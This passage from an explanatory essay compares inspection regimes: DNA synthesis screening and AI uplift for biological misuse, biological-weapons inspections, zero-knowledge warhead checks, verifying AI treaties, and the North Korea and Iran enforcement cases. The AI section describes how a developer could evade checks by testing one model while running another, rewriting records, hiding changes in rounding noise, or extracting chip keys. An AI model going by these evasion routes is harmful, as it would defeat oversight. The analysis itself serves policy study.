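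No general federal law requires companies to screen orders from other customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap with existing text. In June, an open letter in GEN (2026), signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening. But Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that a bipartisan Senate bill has not moved since January. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* reports that California has extra requirements for purchases by its public universities.

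Other governments have taken different approaches:

- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments.
- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary.
- **China:** The Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them. It does not spell out a general duty for DNA companies to screen orders.

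American rules may spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its own country has less reason to adopt it.

### Where screening falls short

Specialists generally welcomed the November policy but doubted that it went far enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes several of them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but that some key wording leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover DNA-making machines already in laboratories, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot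 to do quickly and may not get enough money.

Software often recognises a dangerous sequence by its similarity to known dangerous ones, but Chan and colleagues explain that AI design tools can produce sequences that look very different and may still do the same thing. Developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence does, which is harder than checking for similarity.

Partial coverage also gives less protection than the percentage of suppliers covered suggests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers worldwide to screen orders and customers by 2030. Up to one in five suppliers would still not screen, and an attacker needs only one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants companies and governments to keep it unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous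 order through. This protects the system but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it works, whereas the IAEA publishes far more about how it checks nuclear material.

### Two attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had thousands of followers, assets that some estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with scientific training, including a former graduate student in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people.

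A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later interviewed imprisoned members. The interviews suggest that the cult chose people for loyalty as much as ability. They also suggest that, although the cult could buy equipment, these people lacked tacit knowledge, the practical experience that scientists pick up over years of working beside others who have it.

But the case is weak evidence that others will fail too. The cult kept trying for years without the police stopping it, and its chemists succeeded even though its biologists failed. A better-run group might have noticed the cult's mistakes. There are also too few comparable cases to estimate a failure rate.

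In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on the wrong scientist, who later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. It eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

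If the FBI was right, the anthrax attacker had the skill and the materials because his job required them. He would have passed a customer check, and an inspector would have found him working in a laboratory that was supposed to have anthrax. Since 2012, American rules have required extra checks on people with access to the most dangerous agents. These checks depend on colleagues noticing that something is wrong, and each new biodefence laboratory adds more people to watch.

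### AI and the skill barrier

Until recently, the cases of Aum and Ivins supported a fairly reassuring view: the people who can do the work are few, and nearly all of them have no wish to hurt anyone. AI could change the first part. The arithmetic is simple, though the inputs are invented. If 30,000 people are capable and one in 100,000 would attempt mass murder, the expected number of capable attackers is

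30,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.3

If AI made three million people capable and the same share of them, one in 100,000, were willing, 30 people would be both. That number therefore depends on how far AI can replace practical experience.

Chan and colleagues describe two early studies that found little effect. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a RAND exercise, AI did not significantly improve the viability of attack plans. Both studies tested planning and knowledge rather than laboratory work.

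In a later laboratory trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025 on tasks that resembled parts of a virus-building procedure. The AI users were not significantly better at completing the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. This is the best direct evidence that tacit skill still matters, but developers have released much stronger models since.

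Results for work on a computer are very different. In a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a virology troubleshooting test, the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. AI agents have also written instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. Such a robot could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, though someone still has to own it and keep it supplied.

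Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis according to which the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A novice may still fail to carry out accurate instructions, however. Chan and colleagues found no published case of scientists building and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI, and they conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones.

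Help from AI will probably vary between users. A lone novice still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. Someone with basic university training may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Many people have this training, and most rules on dangerous research barely apply to them. A biology graduate working outside a university may never deal with a biosafety committee or apply for a federal grant.

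Panjabi, who ran biosecurity at the White House under President Biden, thinks AI has not yet removed the need for DNA, equipment and a working laboratory. He would expand screening at the places where a design becomes physical, including DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of DNA-synthesis machines. He also wants governments to agree in advance what they will do if someone without advanced training uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require an expert.

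Much of the evidence about real users comes from AI companies. Panjabi describes five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, which is close to the subject of the 2011 dispute. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended the users' access to its models but not to their laboratories or to other companies' models.

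## Whether inspectors can check without learning secrets

A drug company that has never made a weapon may still have a lot to hide from its competitors. The simplest way to prove that a tank holds insulin-making bacteria rather than anthrax would be to give an inspector a sample. But *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) reports that the DNA in the bacteria that make human insulin has been valued at more than $1 billion. Because bacteria multiply, a thief could grow more from just a drop of the sample.

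The most convincing evidence is often what its owner most wants to protect. This is a problem for a nuclear-armed state that wants to prove it is dismantling a real warhead, and for an AI developer that wants to prove its model passed a safety test. Any rule that lets an honest owner hide something also helps a dishonest one. Soviet officials, for example, cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of certain laboratories.

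### What the drug companies objected to

In 1996, the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, supported the aims of the BWC but had three main fears about inspections: companies might lose trade secrets, a false accusation might ruin their reputation, and the new rules might be costly. Tucker reports that PhRMA also worried about hostile governments requesting visits to harass companies or conduct industrial espionage.

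It therefore wanted inspectors to come only after a formal accusation, and only if three quarters of the new organisation's executive council approved. The inspected company would have the final say on what counted as a trade secret. That would protect an honest company well, but a company making weapons could withhold evidence by calling it a trade secret.

PhRMA argued that its members had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals because they spent so much on research. In *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, Douglas Brown of the US Commerce Department adds that even the arrangement of a production line can be confidential. Tucker writes that the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments also preferred less intrusive inspections, which would better protect biodefence and other sensitive military programmes.

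One reply was that drug plants already let in health regulators to check their manufacturing. But those regulators work for the company's own government, while a treaty inspector might come from a rival country.

Some of the dispute was negotiable. In August 2000, industry scientists and members of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured a strong protocol, published a joint article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). Both groups accepted yearly declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. They also agreed that the manager of a private site, not the government, should decide what to show inspectors. They still disagreed about visits when no one had alleged a violation, which the Federation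 members considered essential and industry thought not worth the risk.

### What happened in trial visits

Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* describes the managed access rules in the July 1998 draft. A team of at most four or six people (negotiators had not settled which) would normally stay no longer than 48 hours. The host could put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the angle from which inspectors saw something. Inspectors could take part in sampling only if the site offered it, and the site's own staff would do the work. In return, the host had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. Pakistan wanted to restrict inspectors further, with zones they could not enter at all.

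The host could also let inspectors choose a few buildings or documents at random instead of showing them everything. Suppose a plant has 100 production records, ten of which would reveal forbidden work. Inspectors who pick 20 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and an honest company keeps four fifths of its records private. The method fails if the company keeps a second, false set of records and has inspectors choose from that.

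Several governments tested such visits, and Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, collects their findings:

- **Australia** inspected a commercial biotechnology company and used random selection of production records. The team concluded that a routine inspection could check a declaration without disrupting production or exposing confidential information.
- **Brazil and Britain** visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo. The team came away with a much better understanding of the site, and reported no harm to commercial interests.
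- **Canada** held a practice visit at a defence research establishment. Comparing different records with each other proved the best way to clear up discrepancies.

An American trial at a government-owned site went less well. Brown reports that the visitors picked up a limited amount of proprietary information and became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though the hosts offered alternatives. He concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site was not doing illicit work.

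The favourable trials show that honest inspectors can learn something useful without taking secrets, so managed access addressed much of the concern about trade secrets. The trials are weak evidence about spies, since presumably nobody on the teams was trying to steal anything. Managed access did less to protect a company's reputation, because keeping inspectors out of a room can itself look like evidence of guilt.

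Some people in the industry were willing to keep working on trial inspections after the protocol failed. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan more of them. Governments have since experimented with voluntary peer reviews, which France proposed in 2011. In these reviews, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a country invites others to assess parts of how it carries out the BWC, sometimes with visits to facilities. A government with a secret programme can choose not to invite anyone, or can show visitors something else.

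Chemical companies have been subject to managed access since the 1990s. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advises them to identify confidential business information before inspectors arrive and to have records ready to support their declarations. Hiding a room or a document from inspectors leaves more questions unanswered at a biological site, where they usually have no quantities to check instead.

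### Proving that a warhead is real

IAEA safeguards do not cover the warheads of the nuclear powers, and treaties between the United States and Russia mostly limited missiles and bombers. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them first. If a treaty required states to destroy warheads, inspectors would also have to confirm that the warheads were real, because a state could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that concern about leaks had prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than 50 years.

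The older solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the object, and a computer compares the result with an agreed test, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Inspectors see only a green light for yes or a red light for no. The electronics hide the measurements, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains.

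But both sides have to trust the device. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that an inspector could use it to steal secret data, while the host could tamper with it so that harmless objects pass as warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers also make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify.

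In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each and wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him the number.

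1. Alice and Bob agree on a total of 100.
2. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 63 marbles into each of two bags.
3. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bag.
4. Bob counts the marbles in each bag and gets 100 both times.

Bob now has some evidence that the cups matched, but he already knew the number 100, so he has learned nothing about the 37.

Suppose Alice cheats and the second cup holds only 30. She could put 63 marbles in one bag and 70 in the other, but both totals will be 100 only if Bob pairs the cups and bags as she hoped. She has a one-in-two chance of getting away with it once, and a chance of

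(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 3 per cent

of getting away with it five times in a row. If Bob pairs them the other way, he counts 93 and 107 and learns that the cups differ by seven. So the method protects Alice's secret only if she is honest, which gives her another reason not to cheat.

With warheads, a beam of neutrons passes through each object onto a set of detectors, much as in an X-ray. Each detected neutron leaves a bubble, and the bubbles replace the marbles. The host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with a negative image of a reference warhead, and the inspector chooses which set to use with which object. If the objects match, the image and the negative add up to the agreed count everywhere, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

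Neutron counts vary at random, so the match is never exact. In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the agreed count was 5,000 bubbles. Random variation would be about 71 bubbles (√5,000), or 1.4 per cent. A fake whose count differed from the real warhead's by much less than that would be hard to detect without more measurements.

The inspector also needs to know that the reference warhead is real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests picking one at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

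Researchers have tested the idea in laboratories. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (May 2026) demonstrated a related method from start to finish. The method's circuits contain no digital logic, software or programmable parts, which leaves far fewer places to hide a malicious change. The paper also cites Chinese work on a zero-knowledge system, so interest extends beyond the United States. No treaty has used any of these methods yet.

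### What an AI inspector would need to see

Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that most rules on AI require a verifier to identify which models, data and code a developer used, and then test them. All of these are valuable, and some are private.

| Claim to check | Evidence that would settle it | What the evidence would give away |
|---|---|---|
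| The developer trained the model as declared | Training code, data and copies of the weights saved along the way | Methods that competitors could copy |
| The model in use is the one that passed the test | The weights | The whole product |
| The model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities | The questions and the model's answers | Possibly dangerous knowledge, and the means to prepare for the test |
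| Certain outputs came from the declared model | Records of requests and answers | Customers' private information |

A basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that anyone can calculate from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A developer could give a verifier the hash of a model without revealing the model, and the verifier could later check whether another file contains the same model.

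Confidential computing could let a verifier test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. A chip with this feature keeps the data it is processing encrypted or sealed off, so that in principle even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also produces a signed statement of which program it loaded. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The verifier and the developer first check the signed statement to make sure the chip will run only the agreed test. The developer then sends the chip the encrypted weights, and the verifier sends the encrypted questions. The chip runs the test and releases the score and the model's hash.

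However, the signature can be trusted only if the key inside the chip stays secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from Intel hardware. Anyone with such a key could sign false statements. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a data centre's owner always has. Governments may also distrust the company that made the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems and warn that countries might have to replace insecure chips.

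They also propose checking a sample of a training run on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have physically secured. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, and the cluster repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, using the declared code and data. It reports only whether its results match the saved copies.

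If a run had 1,000 intervals and the developer had lied about 50 of them, an inspector who repeated 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one lie, using roughly 6 per cent of the original computation. If the developer had lied about only one interval, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. IAEA inspectors use the same calculation to decide how many cans of plutonium to measure.

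Repeating a calculation may also not give exactly the same result, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small mismatches, and a cheat could try to hide changes within them. A developer might also design data or code to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

AI chips with confidential computing are already on sale, but the feature is meant to protect customers' data, not to enforce treaties. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that trusted clusters and suitable devices for monitoring traffic between chips still had to be built. They expected that states could probably get around the technical checks until research progressed substantially. By December 2026 no agreement between governments relied on these methods.

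### Easy to shield and easy to fake

Inspecting without exposing secrets is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons or biotechnology, at least in theory, because a computer can test a file without anyone looking at it and release only the answer. Measuring a warhead reveals information about its design, so physicists had to invent a way to cancel that information out. Everyone who walks through a vaccine plant learns something about it, and no device can reduce the purpose of the work there to a yes-or-no answer.

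But inspectors who test a warhead are at least testing the object in front of the detector. An AI developer can submit one model for testing and run another elsewhere, because copies are very easy to make. It can also rewrite the records of what its chips did last month, and inspectors will find no physical residue, like uranium particles on a wall, that exposes the change. A hash can show that two files are identical, but not that a data centre used either of them. For that, a verifier needs evidence from outside the files, such as how many chips the developer has and how much power they drew.

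Baker thinks the remaining secrecy concerns would be manageable if engineers could develop private and secure ways to inspect chips. Governments would probably have to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is weaker for leaks, because a model's weights are the finished product, whereas someone who stole a warhead design would still need plutonium. AI developers therefore have good reason to demand more proof that an inspection is secure than nuclear plant operators ever did.

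## What happens after a violation is found

When inspectors find a violation, governments still have to decide how to respond. In a 1961 essay called *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the prospect of detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the response than it gains from the violation.

Some critics of the nuclear system also think the response to a violation depends far more on power and interest than on how well inspectors can measure uranium, and that people therefore overstate the system's success. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern but never formally found a violation. A year later it did find one in Iran.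 Defenders of the Board reply that South Korea's amounts were tiny and that it cooperated, while Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years. They have a point, but the Board consists of 35 governments, and their alliances may also have influenced its decisions.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

A nuclear case goes through four stages:

1. Inspectors report a suspected violation to the IAEA's director general, who takes it to the Board.
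2. The Board decides by majority vote, and no country has a veto. It doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. It can act if the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing.
3. The Board tells the state to correct the problem and can report it to the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help. Suspending the state's rights as a member takes a two-thirds vote of the IAEA's General Conference, in which all members sit, on the Board's recommendation.
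4. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes, with none of the five permanent members voting against.

Since 1991 the IAEA Board has reported six countries to the UN Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had already admitted past violations. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

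The biological route has no equivalent of the first two stages. Under Article V of the BWC, a member that suspects a violation can call a consultative meeting. Cuba did so in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, but the meeting could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, Russia called the next meeting, accusing Ukraine and the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States replied that it had paid to make public health and veterinary laboratories safer. The members met in Geneva that September but reached no conclusion, which would have required consensus among all those present, including the accuser and the accused.

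Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that the Council's members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A UN disarmament official had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had no mandate or technical capacity to investigate one.

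| | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | IAEA inspectors | The accusing government |
| Who judges it first | The Board, by majority | A meeting of members, by consensus |
| Who can impose UN sanctions | The Security Council | The Security Council |
| Latest case | Iran, September 2026: the Board voted 23 to 3 to report it | Ukraine and the United States, November 2022: the Council rejected an investigation |

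Russia offered little evidence, so the Council was probably right to reject its proposal. But a well-founded complaint against any permanent member could fail in the same way. The nuclear system at least lets a majority of governments put an official finding on record, even if the Council then does nothing.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement take effect until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors dated samples from the plant. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium that has built up shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could tell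 how much.

The agency asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold the waste. American satellite photographs, which the Board saw in February 1993, showed that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. North Korea refused the inspection, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

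In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The United States considered bombing the site but made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bomb material.

The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming it had only one day's notice left to give. The Board reported North Korea to the Council a second time, and the Council again imposed no penalty. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and UN sanctions on its nuclear programme followed within a week. It has since tested five more, and outside estimates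 put its arsenal at around 50 warheads.

The North Korean case supports the critics, because the measurements revealed the violation but the response failed to stop it. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of the North's artillery.

But detection did delay North Korea's weapons program. The fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and it stayed in storage under IAEA monitoring for eight years. North Korea also stopped building two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and it never finished them.

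### Iran before the strikes

Sanctions came sooner for Iran. An opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

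In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment and accept extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops.

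By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons usually use about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enrichment is already done at 60. In terms of the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235, the stock comes to

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has also said it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

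On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June.

### How the agency lost track of the uranium

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. But Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution asking for information about the uranium.

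In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not let inspectors in. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, beginning a wider war, and inspections stopped once more. That spring, inspectors could visit only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the working power station at Bushehr.

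In June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again. In November the agency still had no access to the bombed sites or the uranium. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

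Inspectors cannot restore continuity of knowledge in a single visit after losing it for this long. Suppose they return and find 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium. The missing 40.9 kg, which contains almost exactly one significant quantity, could be under rubble or in a hidden store. Inspectors might have to dig through collapsed tunnels to find out, and even then they might not be certain.

### Two accounts of why access stopped

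Iran attributes the loss of access to the attacks. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worried that information from inspections might leak, since the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement demanding credible assurances against further attacks, according to *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Press TV also accuses the agency of issuing unfounded warnings that Israel and the United States used to justify the strikes.

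The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the damaged sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Both accounts are incomplete. Iran did not cause the first interruption, because the agency withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran's fear of new attacks was also reasonable, since more came in February 2026. But that fear does not explain why Iran has never reported where the uranium is, or why inspectors still cannot visit undamaged sites other than Bushehr. Iran had also restricted inspectors for four years before anyone bombed it. It may have been keeping the uncertainty as leverage, hiding the uranium from another strike, or both.

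For safeguards in general, the order of events in June 2025 may matter more than who was to blame. Israel bombed Iran's declared nuclear facilities a day after the Board ruled against Iran. Israel says it acted to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and it might have attacked whatever the Board had decided. Even so, the timing gives other governments a reason to tell inspectors less.

### How far the veto reaches

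The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the UN Security Council veto, called "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. Without one, the old sanctions would return. Russia, which could veto new sanctions, therefore couldn't use its veto to stop the old ones from returning.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2025. Four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, which Russia called illegal.

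But sanctions also need someone to watch for violations. The panel of experts meant to do this for Iran never started work, because Council members did not approve its appointment. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). A Russian veto had ended similar monitoring of North Korea in 2024. The sanctions on both countries remain legally in force.

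Eight days before the veto, the Board had reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described new penalties as unlikely because Russia and China could block them. Both had been willing to pressure Iran in 2006. The IAEA's evidence is no weaker now, but relations between the major powers are much worse.

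The United States can still act alone, for example by shutting companies that trade with Iran out of its banking system. Such sanctions can hurt more than the UN's, but they depend entirely on American policy. In 2018 the United States reimposed them even though Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

### The review conference of May 2026

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, which ended in New York on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a line in the draft stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian facilities. The conference president,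 Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

Even that draft had become much weaker over the four weeks. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) warns that many other members will conclude that the five care only about stopping new nuclear powers. The five will find it harder to persuade other countries to support punishing a violator if those countries think the treaty is unfair.

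The 2026 NPT conference's failure to reach agreement had no direct legal effect. Every obligation in the treaty still applies, and the conference has no power to punish anyone. The treaty also survived earlier conferences that failed to agree, including those of 1980, 1990 and 2005. But the 2026 meeting shows that members cannot agree even on how to describe the most serious current case.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

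In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Roughly 30 countries have at least looked into building them, but only nine have them today: the five recognised powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Defenders of the nuclear system see this as its main achievement, and Chatham House, though critical of the system, calls the record impressive.

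The number alone cannot show that safeguards were responsible. The table gives the usual explanations for six countries that gave up a weapons effort.

| Country | Main reasons for stopping | Part played by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, an expectation of American help in a war | Little; it decided before NPT inspections began |
| South Korea, 1970s | American threats to withdraw support | Little |
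| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | American pressure, and a defector's information | Some; they found irregularities at a research reactor |
| South Africa, around 1990 | The end of the Cold War and of apartheid | None in the decision; they later checked that it had dismantled its six bombs |
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in war | They missed the programme beforehand and then dismantled it |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, secret talks, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts | Little in the decision; they checked the dismantling |

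Alliances and pressure account for more of these decisions than safeguards do. South Korea and Taiwan, unlike North Korea, relied on the United States for their defence, so American threats influenced them strongly. The cost and difficulty of the work mattered too. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that weapons projects begun since 1970 have taken much longer than earlier ones and have often failed, which he attributes largely to bad management. Libya, for example, left much of the equipment it had bought in its boxes.

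However, the table includes only countries that had already started. Safeguards may have their greatest effect on governments that never try to build a bomb because they can see that their neighbours aren't trying either. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other, and neither built a bomb. In a statistical study published in 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater likelihood that countries with little interest in the bomb would join. They studied the treaty as a whole, so their result doesn't separate the effect of inspections from that of the promise itself or the benefits of membership.

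Safeguards have also kept countries from taking the easiest route to a bomb, which is to divert material from declared facilities. No country is known to have built a bomb with material taken from under full IAEA safeguards while inspectors still had access. North Korea separated its first plutonium before its agreement took effect, and the rest after it had expelled the inspectors. Other violators tried to build secret plants, which was expensive and took years. That gave other governments more time to notice and respond, although their responses have ranged from supplying North Korea with fuel oil under a 1994 deal to bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

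The critics are right that inspections alone have rarely stopped a determined government, but measurement still matters. In 1993 and 2006 the IAEA's Board had physical evidence that governments could use in their arguments, whereas the BWC's members in 2022 had only Russia's claims and the replies to them.

### What the rarity of biological attacks shows

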